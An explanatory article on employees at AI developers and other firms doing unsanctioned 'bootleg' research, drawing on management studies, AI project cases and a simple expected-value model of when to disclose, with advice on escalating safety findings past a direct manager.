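# Disclosure of unsanctioned research by employees at AI developers

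## What unsanctioned research is and why it is hidden

Unsanctioned research is work that an employee starts for an organisation's benefit without approval from anyone entitled to give it. Management scholars have written about it since the 1960s, and call it *bootlegging* when the employee also hides it from senior management. At a company that develops AI models, the work might be a new training method, a prototype product, or a test for dangerous behaviour in a model about to go on sale. If the work produces results, the employee has to decide whether to disclose it to the decision makers, the people who can approve, fund or stop a project. Disclosure means telling them that the work exists and what it found.

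The detailed evidence on that decision comes from interviews and surveys in other industries. The evidence from AI developers consists of individual cases, most of them described by only one side, and they mainly help explain why a researcher might want to bypass the approval process.

### What counts as bootlegging

*Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) defines bootleg work as work that employees start themselves outside any official programme, hide from senior management, and intend to benefit the company. Later writers often borrow this definition. The paper studied senior scientists and engineers at a large multinational, referred to as Neptune.

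Unsanctioned research can be called hidden even when some people at the company know about it. Colleagues often know about a bootleg project and sometimes help with it, and the line manager may know too. In a doctoral thesis based on interviews with 55 engineers and scientists, Masoudnia (2012) counts a project as clandestine if senior managers and decision makers don't know about it, even if a middle manager does. Krueger and Buchwald (2019), in *Motivation as Determinant of Bootlegging Innovation*, also treat the secrecy as directed mainly at upper management, though their paper is conceptual and has no data.

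Masoudnia also says that bootlegging begins when the employee spends a significant amount of the organisation's time and resources, and ends when the employee asks the decision makers for approval. Reading papers or searching patents does not count. Unsanctioned research is a wider category than bootlegging, since an employee can skip approval without hiding anything. Off-roadmap work is wider still, covering anything outside the organisation's current plan, including work that managers tolerate or openly allow.

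The intended benefit is the hardest part of the definition to check, because it rests on what the employee says. Masoudnia's interviewees named benefit to the organisation as their main motive and put personal rewards second, chiefly respect, learning and the satisfaction of inventing. They had some reason to put the organisation first, since they were describing their own rule-breaking to a stranger. The criterion also fits safety work awkwardly. A test showing that a model is unsafe may delay a launch and cost the company money, and the researcher who ran it may have meant to benefit the public as much as the employer.

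### Neighbouring practices

Some firms give researchers time for projects of their own choosing: 15% of working hours under a rule at 3M, 20% at Google. Using this time is not bootlegging, because the firm has approved the hours even if nobody has approved the topic. Bootlegging still happens at firms that offer it. Mainemelis (2010), in *Stealing Fire*, describes a 3M engineer who ignored a manager's order to stop a line of research or be fired, and who went on to invent a tape slitter that 3M later celebrated as one of its most important process innovations. Mainemelis argues that free time can encourage such defiance, because people grow attached to an idea while they are free to work on it and find it harder to drop when a manager turns it down. At an AI developer, free hours also do not provide computing time, and a researcher without a computing allocation can write code but cannot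 train a large model.

Officially created separate teams, often called skunk works after a wartime unit at Lockheed, have a senior manager's backing, but most of the organisation does not know what they are doing. Bootlegging is hidden from the senior manager, though close colleagues may know about it. Moonlighting, which uses the employer's equipment for private gain, and sabotage, which aims at harm, are not bootlegging because neither is intended to benefit the employer.

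Mainemelis studies *creative deviance*, which is narrower than bootlegging. It means continuing to work on an idea, openly or in secret, after a manager has ordered the work to stop. *Creativity and the Arts of Disguise* (Mainemelis and Sakellariou, 2022) distinguishes a bootlegger, who bypasses the approval process, from a creative deviant, who defies a refusal. The difference matters for disclosure because an employee who defied a refusal has to explain the disobedience as well as the project. Of the 55 researchers Masoudnia interviewed, 34 said they might pursue a rejected idea, 14 said they would not, six worked in places where ideas were not rejected outright, and one was saving rejected ideas for retirement.

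### Structural strain

The usual explanation for unsanctioned research goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) separates the goals that a society teaches its members to want from the means it accepts for reaching them. People who accept both conform, while those who keep the goal but drop the approved means engage in what Merton called "innovation", which for him included fraud and cheating at cards. He was writing about American society and its regard for money, but the mechanism is general. When people have absorbed a goal but have no effective approved way to reach it, a gap known as structural strain, some of them will use an unapproved way.

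Mainemelis applied the idea of strain to firms. In this version, the goal is creativity, the norm is obedience to managers, and strain is a shortage of resources to develop all the new ideas that staff propose. Staff do not need permission to have an idea or to judge it worth pursuing, but they do need permission to spend materials, money and working hours on it. With resources fixed, encouraging new ideas therefore produces strain. If a firm can support ten projects and a campaign for new ideas raises the number of proposals from twenty to fifty, the number it must turn away rises from ten to forty. Mainemelis offered this as theory, without data, but Mainemelis and Sakellariou cite later empirical studies that link higher strain to more work through unofficial channels.

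Featherstone and Deflem (2003) argue in *Anomie and Strain* that Merton had two theories, one of strain and one of anomie, which readers tend to conflate. In the theory of anomie, a culture values the goal so much more than the rules that people stop feeling bound by the rules. A researcher with ample resources might then skip approval because nobody in a results-focused laboratory minds. *Normative enforcement* is how strictly a workplace punishes departures from its rules, whatever the result. The two explanations call for different remedies, since more resources would ease a shortage but would not make people take the rules seriously.

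At an AI developer, the scarce resources are computing time, access to models and a place on the roadmap, the company's plan for what it will build. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), OpenAI researchers must apply to top executives for computing credits and access to technology to start projects. Several people close to the company told the Financial Times, which did the original reporting, that researchers working on things other than language models had often been refused in the preceding months, or had received too little to validate their research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that account and said that long-term, foundational research took the majority of the company's computing power, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" under way. Both accounts could be true, because a company can run hundreds of such projects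 and still turn others away. A company in that position is under strain in Mainemelis's sense.

Official standing does not guarantee resources. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to research how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to that share. They also said that higher-ups routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity meant for new projects between quarterly budget meetings.

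None of this is evidence of bootlegging, though a refusal does give someone a reason to hide work. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data. People close to him told the Financial Times that he appealed for more computing power and staff, that leadership turned him down, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist. He had asked openly, and he left in January 2026 after being refused.

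### Why hide the work instead of asking

Many bootleggers never ask for approval. Masoudnia's interviewees gave a range of reasons, including that the idea was immature, that decision makers would not understand it, and that official status would bring pressure to deliver. He traced all of these reasons to uncertainty about the idea, most of it technical. Employees in that position need evidence to get approval, but they need the time and equipment that come with approval to gather it.

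Researchers at Neptune had no free time for pet projects and had to declare how they spent their hours, which managers then audited. One senior engineer told Criscuolo and colleagues that managers had dismissed a product idea as an old failure that consumers would hate. The engineer and a fellow technologist made the product by hand, gave it to ten people living nearby, and reported back that nine of them thought it fantastic. The engineer said that data "changes the whole power balance". Fear of punishment is another reason to hide such work. Neptune's staff were so wary of admitting to bootlegging in a company-backed survey that Criscuolo and colleagues made it anonymous.

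A handmade sample is cheap, which limits the comparison with AI. The nearest equivalent would be a small experiment run on computing time that the company had granted for something else. When spare resources ran out, Masoudnia's interviewees similarly diverted them from official projects. An idea that can only be shown to work in a large training run would be much harder to hide, at least where executives control each allocation of computing time.

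A project can be partly hidden and partly open. Mainemelis and Sakellariou followed an advertising campaign at one subsidiary of a multinational confectionery company as it happened. The local managers moved the campaign back and forth between official and unofficial channels, concealing selected parts from headquarters. They used unofficial channels to escape the company's rules and returned to official ones to secure money and legitimacy. In this account, strain is a matter of degree, because a project can have some of the resources it needs, or have approval at one time and not at another. An AI experiment with an approved budget and an undeclared second purpose would also be partly hidden.

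### Disclosure, publication and suppression

Telling the decision makers differs from partial disclosure, publication and outside disclosure. An employee who tells only their direct manager has made a *partial disclosure*, since the manager often has no power to approve the project. Masoudnia found that the work normally stayed hidden from everyone above the manager. *Publication* releases results to the world through the organisation's ordinary channels and with its consent, so leadership usually already knows about the work. *Outside disclosure* means telling a regulator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public, whether or not the employee has told leadership first. Mainemelis distinguishes whistleblowing from creative deviance because a whistleblower appeals to the norms of wider society when breaking the organisation's, while a researcher who keeps working on a forbidden prototype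 does not.

Leaders can also withhold findings, which is a different problem from employees hiding projects. According to the trade publication Capacity, Tom Cunningham, who worked on OpenAI's economic research team, reportedly complained in an email to colleagues that the company was reluctant to release research that could make AI look bad. This is one departing employee's allegation. If it is right, the obstacle was the company's reluctance to publish, and better reporting from staff to leaders would not have removed it.

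### The two interview studies of disclosure

Two sets of researchers have asked bootleggers directly why they reveal their work. Masoudnia first tried case studies arranged through companies but gave them up. The staff he reached through their managers described only their successes, senior managers knew little about what went on in their laboratories, and R&D managers disliked a subject that implied they were not in control.

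He then interviewed the engineers themselves. Between early 2010 and mid-2011 he approached 617 people, identified 93 as bootleggers, interviewed 60 and kept 55 of the interviews. He found eight of the 60 through his personal network and the rest through seven conferences and professional events. He had hoped interviewees would refer him to others, but most hesitated to name bootleggers in their own company. The interviews averaged 72 minutes and took place away from the office, and he switched off the recorder before asking about failed projects. The 55 interviewees worked for 34 companies in healthcare, electronic sensors and controls, information technology and telecommunications, and 41 of them had a doctorate or its equivalent.

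Masoudnia's recruiting may have tilted the sample towards people at odds with management, because he took complaints that managers did not understand the technology as a sign that he was talking to a bootlegger. However, all but two of the interviewees seemed content in their jobs. Each described in detail one completed project they chose, so the fullest accounts leave out ongoing work. No manager gave their version of events. Masoudnia accepts that bootleggers may not be the best judges of their projects' value.

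The other study, from 2016, is smaller and comes from Iran. The researchers interviewed 18 employees of 15 firms in information technology, telecommunications, medicine and pharmaceuticals, many of them twice, for a total of 33 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each. They found participants by asking top managers who was likely to be bootlegging, a method similar to the one Masoudnia had abandoned. Because managers already suspected these employees, the sample probably misses people who never disclose anything. The researchers also suspected that religious and cultural beliefs affected how soon people came forward, which makes it harder to apply the results to other countries.

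Neither study included an AI developer, and both concerned new products and processes, not discoveries that something was unsafe. Neither used a random sample, so their results may help explain why some bootleggers disclose their work but can't be used to estimate what share of them do.

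## Deciding when to disclose, and how much feasibility evidence to gather first

Bootleggers mostly disclose their work once they expect the decision makers to approve it. Masoudnia attributed their secrecy to uncertainty about the idea, and concluded that they no longer have a reason to hide it once they have enough evidence to make approval likely. One middle manager in telecommunications research said there was "no need to hide" the project once there was a prototype. Of the 55 projects that interviewees described in detail, 49 reached the decision makers. The other six did not, mostly because the idea had failed or no longer promised the company any financial benefit.

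Other answers in the interviews fit this explanation. Fifteen interviewees preferred official projects and another 15 preferred a mixture of official and bootleg work, so many of them would probably have worked in the open if they could. Masoudnia found nobody who bootlegged for the pleasure of doing something forbidden, a motive Augsdörfer had reported earlier. In nine cases the interviewee disclosed partly because the project could go no further in secret. One product developer, for example, was ready to build the idea into a product, which nobody could do covertly.

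Fear of a final rejection also encouraged people to wait to disclose. Fourteen interviewees could not have returned to their project if the decision makers had rejected it. Masoudnia infers from their answers across the interviews that people in that position will wait until they are confident of approval.

Some interviewees timed their disclosure for reasons that had little to do with evidence. One waited for a deadline to pass, so that management could spare staff for the project. Another waited until a deadline was close and the alternative method had failed, which left the hidden technology as the only practical solution. Others waited for the company president to visit, or for customers to ask for the product. Waiting for the alternative to fail made the bootlegger's case easier to make, but meanwhile the company didn't know it had another option.

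### When 49 projects reached the decision makers

*Feasibility evidence* is any result that makes success more certain, from a first test to a prototype with cost estimates. Masoudnia recorded how much of it each bootlegger had gathered before disclosing. Twenty-three disclosed at proof of concept, when they could show that the idea worked technically. Sixteen waited for a feasibility study, which normally added financial and market data such as production costs, expected sales and market size. Eight had built a prototype, two of them only initial versions. The other two had finished 80% and 90% of the project.

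| Position | Proof of concept | Feasibility study | Prototype | 80–90% complete | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 15 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Senior staff | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Middle managers | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| All | 23 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 49 |

About two thirds of ordinary staff disclosed at proof of concept, compared with two of the 13 middle managers. Masoudnia offers two explanations. Middle managers have better access to resources and can ask more people for help, so they can get further in secret. They may also choose harder projects, which need more evidence to convince anyone. His data give some support to the second explanation. Twelve of the 18 innovations from ordinary staff were incremental, meaning they changed a component but not the basic design, compared with one of the 11 from middle managers. The three senior staff who built prototypes all had strong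 support from their direct managers.

Differences between industries partly reflect how much work a person can do unnoticed. The two nearly finished projects were both software projects at software companies. In healthcare, seven of 12 projects were disclosed at proof of concept, and the only two prototypes were medical devices. Pharmaceutical researchers could barely complete cell tests in secret. Animal tests were even harder to hide, and human trials were impossible. In sensors and controls, eight projects were disclosed at proof of concept, four after a feasibility study and three with a prototype. In telecommunications, three of the eight projects were disclosed at proof of concept, four after a feasibility study and one with a prototype. These numbers are too small to rank the industries.

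AI research resembles both software and pharmaceuticals in some ways. If the software pattern carries over, employees could develop hidden tools to a late stage before disclosing them, but would have to disclose ideas about training large models with only small tests as evidence.

Decision makers turned down only one of the 49 projects immediately after seeing it, as one would expect if bootleggers wait until approval is likely. The low number may also reflect the sample, since each interviewee chose which completed project to describe and may have preferred a success. Approval did not always bring help. Seven projects were still unfinished when Masoudnia did the interviews. In one, management had asked for more data but given no extra resources, and the interviewee had carried on. Another interviewee said management claimed to be interested but "nobody threw money behind it".

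### A simple model of the choice

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an employee has an untested idea and can either disclose it now or test it in secret first. The values below are invented and show, in arbitrary units, what the employee stands to gain or lose.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q | Chance that the idea works | 0.5 |
| p0 | Chance of approval now | 0.2 |
| p1 | Chance of approval with evidence | 0.8 |
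| V | Gain if decision makers approve the idea and it works | 100 |
| R | Loss from a rejection | 20 |
| d | Chance that someone finds out about the hidden work | 0.1 |
| D | Penalty if that happens | 50 |
| c | Cost of the hidden work in time and effort | 5 |

The expected values are:

Disclosing now = p0·q·V − (1 − p0)·R

Waiting = (1 − d)·q·[p1·V − (1 − p1)·R] − d·D − c

If the employee waits, the hidden tests show whether the idea works. If it fails, the employee drops it quietly and never faces a rejection, so q multiplies the whole bracket.

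With these values, disclosing now is worth 10 − 16 = −6. Waiting is worth 34.2 − 5 − 5 = 24.2, so the employee waits. Nearly all of the advantage of waiting comes from persuading the decision makers. If the evidence left the chance of approval at 0.2, waiting would be worth −8.2, slightly worse than disclosing now.

The employee can also abandon the idea, which is worth zero, while disclosing now is worth −6. A company therefore can't get this employee to disclose by watching staff more closely. Once the chance of being found out passes 37.5%, waiting is also worth less than zero, and the employee would abandon the idea without telling the company.

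Early disclosure becomes the better choice if rejection carries no penalty and the chance of early approval, p0, rises to 0.6. Disclosing now is then worth 30, compared with 26 for waiting. Neither change is enough on its own. If the penalty is removed but p0 stays at 0.2, disclosing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 26. If p0 rises to 0.6 but the penalty stays at 20, disclosing now is worth 22 and waiting is worth 24.2.

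For the 14 interviewees who could not have resumed a rejected project, R included losing the project as well as embarrassment. An employee who could continue after a refusal has less to lose by asking early, but would then be defying a decision and would probably face a harsher penalty if discovered.

The same arithmetic can help decide when to stop gathering evidence. Suppose the proof of concept succeeds and the idea is now certain to work. Disclosing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. Building a prototype first might raise the chance of approval to 0.9, but it would add another 10% risk of discovery and another 5 units of work, making it worth only 69.2, so the employee should disclose. If the proof of concept had raised the chance of approval to only 0.5, disclosing would be worth 40 and the prototype would be worth building. Even with a 0.8 chance of approval, a middle manager who faced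 a 2% risk of discovery and 2 units of work might build the prototype, since continuing would be worth 83.2 against 76. These numbers would produce roughly the pattern that Masoudnia found, but many others would too, so the match does not confirm the model.

The employee's calculation leaves out what the company loses by not knowing about the work. The company may be paying another team to solve the same problem, or be about to sell a product that the hidden work shows to be defective. Whether that loss is 10 or 1,000, waiting still comes out 30.2 ahead for the employee. Employees may care about the loss, and Masoudnia's interviewees said they wanted to benefit their organisations, but the ordinary rewards for a successful project don't make them count it.

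The model also treats p1 as fixed, but sensible decision makers would ask what else the employee had tried. The economics paper *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent can run tests that nobody requested and disclose only the favourable results. The decision maker cannot tell whether missing evidence was withheld or never existed, which leads to too much testing and some bad decisions. A bootlegger who presents one successful experiment may likewise have run five and left out the failures. Disclosing the failed experiments too would make the success easier to believe and save others from repeating them.

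The age of a result can also affect when someone discloses it. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a sender whose evidence carries a date discloses bad news only when it is old enough not to lower the receiver's opinion of the current situation. An AI researcher could similarly hold back a poor test result until a newer model had replaced the one tested. Both papers are theoretical, and neither is about bootlegging.

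### The argument over delayed assessment

The argument for waiting is that reviewers reject early ideas too readily. In *Going Underground*, Criscuolo and colleagues argue that formal review gives new ideas too little time to mature and show market potential. Ideas that conflict with a firm's established ways of working are especially likely to fail. Bootlegging lets people postpone the assessment until the idea is better developed. One senior technologist told the organisation about a project only "when it all started to look reasonable".

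Criscuolo and ter Wal, writing for Imperial College Business School, extend the argument to official schemes such as seed funds, where staff bid for small sums to develop an idea. They say that ideas developed in the open are vulnerable to premature criticism even when they have some funding. They cite the Post-it note as an idea that survived out of sight. Its inventor kept working on an unwanted glue for six years after the company abandoned the project.

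Criscuolo and colleagues found in *Going Underground* that researchers who did more bootlegging also had higher innovative performance, and they took care to assess which way the causation ran. They attribute the result to both the freedom to explore unusual directions and the chance to delay assessment. A company could offer that freedom without the secrecy, so the result does not establish how much the delay helps.

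Managers also seem to reward good timing. *How strategic silence enables employee voice to be valued and rewarded* (Parke, Tangirala and colleagues, 2022) examines employees who deliberately hold back ideas or concerns until a better moment. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers did one qualitative study and two field studies. Employees who used silence well considered whether the issue was relevant to the listener's goals, whether they had enough data or a solution, and whether the manager was in a state to listen. Their managers rated them more highly, but managers can only rate the ideas and concerns that eventually reach them. Parke said it was still unknown whether the silence helps the organisation or delays solutions and leaves it worse off in the long run.

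One argument against waiting is that a hidden project competes for time and equipment without going through formal selection, which lets a company compare employees' ideas and balance short-term work against long-term work. Criscuolo and ter Wal acknowledge that R&D managers are accountable for their budgets and have reason to worry about projects outside their control.

Hidden work also gets less criticism. The bootlegger may show it to friendly colleagues, but is unlikely to choose someone who would object. One of the projects in Masoudnia's sample won approval at proof of concept, then failed when official development revealed a technical weakness. Had the employee gone on to build a prototype in secret, the weakness might have taken longer to find, or at least have cost more. Secrecy can also lead to duplicated work. One interviewee was secretly developing a backup for an official project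 and dropped it when the official method worked. That overlap was deliberate, but two researchers who hide their work from management can also repeat each other's experiments without knowing it.

A company might put up with a good deal of waste from delayed disclosure if the delay saved radical ideas that no committee would approve. Masoudnia's results suggest that it rarely does. Of the 39 projects that led to innovations, he classed three as radical, and none created a product that was new to the market. Most improved something the company already made. A reasonable reviewer could probably have approved many of these projects for a short trial. The three interviewees whose direct manager had the power to approve the project all disclosed at proof of concept. Masoudnia thinks they disclosed early because a manager who knows the work is easier to convince. If he is right, a better-informed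 reviewer would remove much of the need to wait.

### AI projects that won backing through early results

Three well-known AI projects began small and gained support as their results improved. None of the available accounts shows that the work was hidden from company leaders, although people sometimes call these side projects, which makes them sound like bootlegging. The accounts come mostly from people who worked on the projects, and all three projects produced something impressive, so these cases offer little evidence about ideas that failed to win support.

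Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for writing and running code, began as a small project that its creator shared openly. Boris Cherny built the first version in a couple of days, he recalled in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He had joined a tiny team called Labs, which built experimental products, and wanted to learn how to use the company's models. He posted an early demonstration on Slack of the model writing a short program to identify the music he was playing, and two people reacted. He then gave the tool to colleagues sitting nearby, and within weeks many people at Anthropic were using it every day.

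Cherny said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Claude Code* that there had been "no master plan". The team wanted signs that people needed the product before adding staff, and watched a chart of daily internal users climb almost vertically. The enthusiasm surprised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalled Amodei asking whether he was forcing engineers to use the product.

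Nobody had told Cherny to build this tool, but experimenting was part of his job, and he said the company already expected that any product it made would involve coding. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs*, which announced an expansion of the team in January 2026, describes the team's purpose as incubating experimental products and credits the same approach with producing Claude Code. The tool won support because colleagues across the company used it, and a hidden project could not have collected that evidence on the same scale.

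Colleagues also knew about the work on OpenAI's entry for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The core team of three described its origins in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Alex Wei pitched a new training technique to colleagues, some of whom were doubtful. Noam Brown, another member of the team, said everybody still felt that Wei should have the freedom to explore it.

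The technique then started to improve performance on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Much of the earlier training had relied on answers that a computer could mark. More people became interested, though some doubts remained. About two months before the contest, one OpenAI researcher thought the team had less than a one-in-three chance of a gold medal, but the model reached gold-medal level. The ideas had come together over roughly six months, and the final push lasted about two months.

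In the model's terms, p0 was high because Wei needed approval only for a limited trial, even though many colleagues doubted the idea. The loss from a disappointing trial would probably have been modest. The team also drew on the work of OpenAI's larger training and computing groups, which would have been hard to do in secret. However, Brown's description of researchers as free to pursue what they think is important is one side's view, and it fits poorly with the refused computing requests that others described to the Financial Times.

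Meena, a chatbot that Daniel De Freitas began as a side project at Google before ChatGPT existed, is a more mixed case. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes it as "under wraps" for years, until Google published a paper about it in 2020. This means the project was hidden from the public, but Google's managers may have known about it. Noam Shazeer, who later joined the project, said in remarks reported by Business Insider (2023) that De Freitas started it in Google's 20% time and recruited helpers who were "ignoring their day jobs". Google therefore permitted De Freitas's original hours, but if Shazeer's description of the helpers is literal, some of them went beyond what it allowed.

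Meena's early results were enough for Google to continue the work, but not to launch the chatbot. Fox Business, citing a former product manager, reported that Google's leadership refused to release it on the grounds that it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team kept working on it, added data and computing power, and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed recorded conversations with it at the company's annual conference. Executives still declined to offer a public demonstration, and De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to start their own company. A Google spokesman said that a research prototype was a long way from a product that people could safely use every day. Evidence that a chatbot can hold a good conversation may justify more research without showing that the chatbot is safe, so a researcher needs to know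 which decision the evidence is meant to support.

### When waiting is hard to defend

Waiting is easiest to justify when delay postpones a benefit and harms nobody. A better training method that reaches management two months late may cost the company some money. The position is different when people are exposed to harm during those two months, or when the company is about to commit itself to something on the basis of a mistake. Waiting for stronger evidence is hard to defend in several situations:

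- The work has found a live security flaw. An attacker may find the same flaw while the researcher is improving the demonstration.
- A test suggests a serious hazard in a model that people are already using, or that the company will soon release. Leaders may be able to limit access or delay the launch while someone repeats the test.
- The hidden experiment is itself dangerous. Examples include training a model to behave harmfully, or giving an experimental agent access to working company systems without the knowledge of the people responsible for them.
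- Customers or other outsiders are taking part without the usual safeguards. Trying a handmade product on neighbours could fall into this group if nobody qualified had checked that it was safe.
- Colleagues are about to take a step that they cannot easily reverse, and the finding would change their minds.

In these cases the researcher doesn't need to persuade anyone to fund a project, so they needn't wait for a proof of concept. A plausible early result is enough to report to someone who can check it, as long as the researcher says how uncertain it is. Waiting for complete data and a receptive manager earns good ratings for ordinary ideas, but someone who has learned to do this may also hold back a warning. Parke and colleagues included concerns as well as ideas in their definition of strategic silence. Knowledge at Wharton points out that most managers do not want staff to keep quiet about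 a looming problem.

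## Telling the direct manager, then the decision makers

Of the 49 projects in Masoudnia's sample that reached the decision makers, 42 did so in two steps. The employee first told their direct manager, often in a hallway chat or a weekly meeting, and then kept working in secret. Later the employee presented the project formally, either in person, through the manager, or through the company's system for submitting ideas.

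Three employees consulted their direct manager at the start, while the rest waited until they had something to show. None of these managers could give permission, and the employees were not asking for it. Projects in the sample stayed hidden from decision makers for more than five months on average, so a manager could know about one well before anyone senior did.

### Why employees tell their manager first

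Masoudnia recorded seven reasons for going to the manager, and the 42 interviewees gave about two each.

| Reason | Interviewees |
| --- | --- |
| Backing when the project went to the decision makers | 22 |
| Freedom to spend more time on it | 17 |
| Keeping the relationship good | 13 |
| Having the manager present the project | 13 |
| Technical advice | 9 |
| Resources such as materials or equipment | 8 |
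| Protection from interruption by senior managers | 5 |

Managers who backed an idea often prepared decision makers to hear it. One senior researcher asked his manager to talk to the manager's boss first. The manager also spoke to another decision maker, and a few days later the researcher was invited to present the idea. In another case, the bootleggers told their manager when they had almost finished their first experiment, so he wouldn't feel they had gone behind his back. He then helped them run some tests.

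The freedom managers gave was mostly working time. One interviewee mentioned in a weekly meeting that an idea was going well, and his boss suggested spending a few weeks on it, so the company was paying for weeks of work that no decision maker had heard of.

All 42 described their relationship with their manager as good or great. But so did 52 of the 55 interviewees overall, which leaves almost nobody to compare them with, so this doesn't show that trust leads to disclosure. Four interviewees also said it had been hard to do any unofficial work under earlier managers they hadn't got on with. Trust may make hidden work easier to start as well as easier to admit to. It is also only one of several factors, and another is practice. *The Presence of Bootlegging Activity in the R&D Department of High-Technology Firms* (Szwejczewski and Masoudnia, 2022) describes all the interviewees as serial bootleggers,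 who had probably learned which managers would help. Someone hiding a project for the first time may judge this less well.

### Going around the manager

The three interviewees who had a poor relationship with their direct manager bypassed that manager. One, at a fairly small company, took the project straight to the managing director. The other two each won the support of a different senior manager on the committee that judged projects. One of them reported to a surgeon with no background in product development, and said that telling him first would have been "an exercise in futility". All three projects reached the decision makers, but three cases can't show how often this works or how it affects the employee's position afterwards.

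The usual advice is against going around the direct manager. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How to Sell Your Ideas up the Chain of Command*, a reprint of a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, recommends making the boss an ally in most cases, especially in political, top-down organisations. Some companies hold skip-level meetings, where employees meet someone above their own boss, and these are a less confrontational way to go around the manager. *Being Bypassed*, a small qualitative study of technology leaders in the United States, describes these meetings as common in industry but inconsistently run and little studied.

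Employees also pay attention to leaders above their direct manager. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) analysed 89 interviews with employees of a large high-technology company, including staff in two R&D units. When interviewees explained what made them willing or unwilling to speak up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. An employee with a sympathetic manager may therefore still stay silent after watching a vice-president humiliate somebody.

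In a few cases the direct manager was also the decision maker, so there was only one person to tell. Masoudnia lists four such interviewees in one passage and three in another, but the total only comes to 49 if there are four. The three who appear in both lists disclosed early, while the fourth waited for a feasibility study. A fifth interviewee also reported to a decision maker but never disclosed his project, although it had made good progress. He thought he might have mentioned it socially, but he sensed that management wasn't interested and took it no further.

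### What a manager may keep from the company

Managers can also help keep a project secret. One software developer said his manager had explicitly told him that he would not involve anyone else. The manager knew he could not get approval for two and a half months of work but thought it was worth doing anyway. By the time the decision makers saw the project, it was nearly finished. Another manager helped hide a project that senior management had either already rejected or placed off limits.

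Four of the five projects that managers shielded in this way reached the decision makers after the proof-of-concept stage, compared with 20 of the other 37 that took the two-step route. The numbers are small, and a difficult project may need both more protection and more evidence, so the shielding may not have caused the delay. However, three interviewees said their manager had advised them to postpone disclosure, to develop the project further or to find a better occasion.

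A middle manager started one project with strong support from his boss, a senior manager. The company's chief executive was the decision maker, but the project never went through a formal presentation and instead appeared in a press release. Although customers liked it, the chief executive did not, and he withheld resources from it without ever officially cancelling it.

Masoudnia concludes that middle managers know more about hidden projects than senior management does, and that senior managers never hear about the ones that fail. This matters most when the finding is about safety. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer finds that a model due for release next week will help users with something dangerous. The researcher tells their manager, who has no authority over the release and decides to wait for a second test. The researcher may feel they have reported the problem, but the people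 who could delay the release still don't know about it.

Each extra level of management makes a warning less likely to reach the decision maker in time. If two managers stand between the researcher and the decision maker, and each has an 80% chance of passing on the warning, it arrives 64% of the time. If each also takes four days, a warning sent a week before the release arrives a day after it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a warning needs a second route when several people have to relay it.

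A researcher with a safety finding should therefore go beyond the manager in any of these situations:

- The manager has no authority to order the check, restriction or delay that the finding may require, and won't agree to take it to someone who has by a definite time.
- The manager asks the researcher to keep quiet or wait for a better moment.
- The manager approved the work in question, or would lose something personally if the finding were true.
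- The company will make the relevant decision before the manager expects to pass the finding on.

The researcher should next tell someone who can act on the finding, or use the company's formal reporting channel if it has one. In most cases the researcher can copy in the manager, to avoid seeming to go behind the manager's back. If the manager may be responsible for the problem, the researcher should ask the person receiving the report before copying the manager in.

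### Timing, allies and framing

Management scholars use the term *issue selling* for the ways staff get senior managers to pay attention to an issue. In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked middle managers what made them think the time was right to raise one. The managers most often mentioned top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* reports a later study in which Dutton and colleagues asked 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe times when they had tried to draw top managers' attention to an issue.

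MacMillan and colleagues (2020) point out that this literature concentrates on middle managers and gives little attention to how other employees get internal problems noticed. A junior researcher may have none of the standing that middle managers already have with their superiors, so the literature's advice needs checking before anyone applies it to a warning about an AI model.

Susan Ashford and James Detert offer some of the best-known advice, and their tactics appear in the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*. One tactic is to wait for the right moment, as some of Masoudnia's interviewees did. A researcher with a safety finding can't wait like that, but can still choose the setting. The American Association for Physician Leadership article cites a study in which managers felt 30% less threatened by suggestions made in private than in front of other employees.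 Arranging a private conversation need not take more than a few hours.

Good timing can also make it easier for a decision maker to reverse an earlier decision. In *Get the Boss to Buy In*, Ashford and Detert describe an engineering manager who wanted to replace a gas-scrubbing system that his boss had chosen only a year before. He mentioned that user reviews of the newer technology had become available only in the past several months, so the boss could agree without admitting to a mistake. A researcher could point out, if true, that a test did not exist when leadership approved a model.

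Allies seem to help with both ideas and warnings, though a warning requires fewer of them. The American Association for Physician Leadership article describes a study in which nearly 60% of employees took their idea to their manager before trying it on a colleague. Bootleggers involve other people more often. In Masoudnia's sample, other people helped with 46 of the 55 projects, and gave advice or support in 40. One senior staff member tried to win over the engineering and marketing groups before pitching to top management.

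*Bootlegging projects in a technology-driven organization* (Stephan, Bubenzer and Fauchart, 2016) compares 15 cases at one multinational and also lists networking among the things that can help a project come out of hiding. Wan Salleh, in a doctoral thesis on bootlegging, argues that management will fully adopt such a project only if people inside and outside the organisation agree on it. He adds that none of this guarantees the bootlegger a successful career. For a safety finding, one qualified colleague who can repeat the test is more useful than a coalition, because recruiting more people takes time and spreads the details of a possible hazard.

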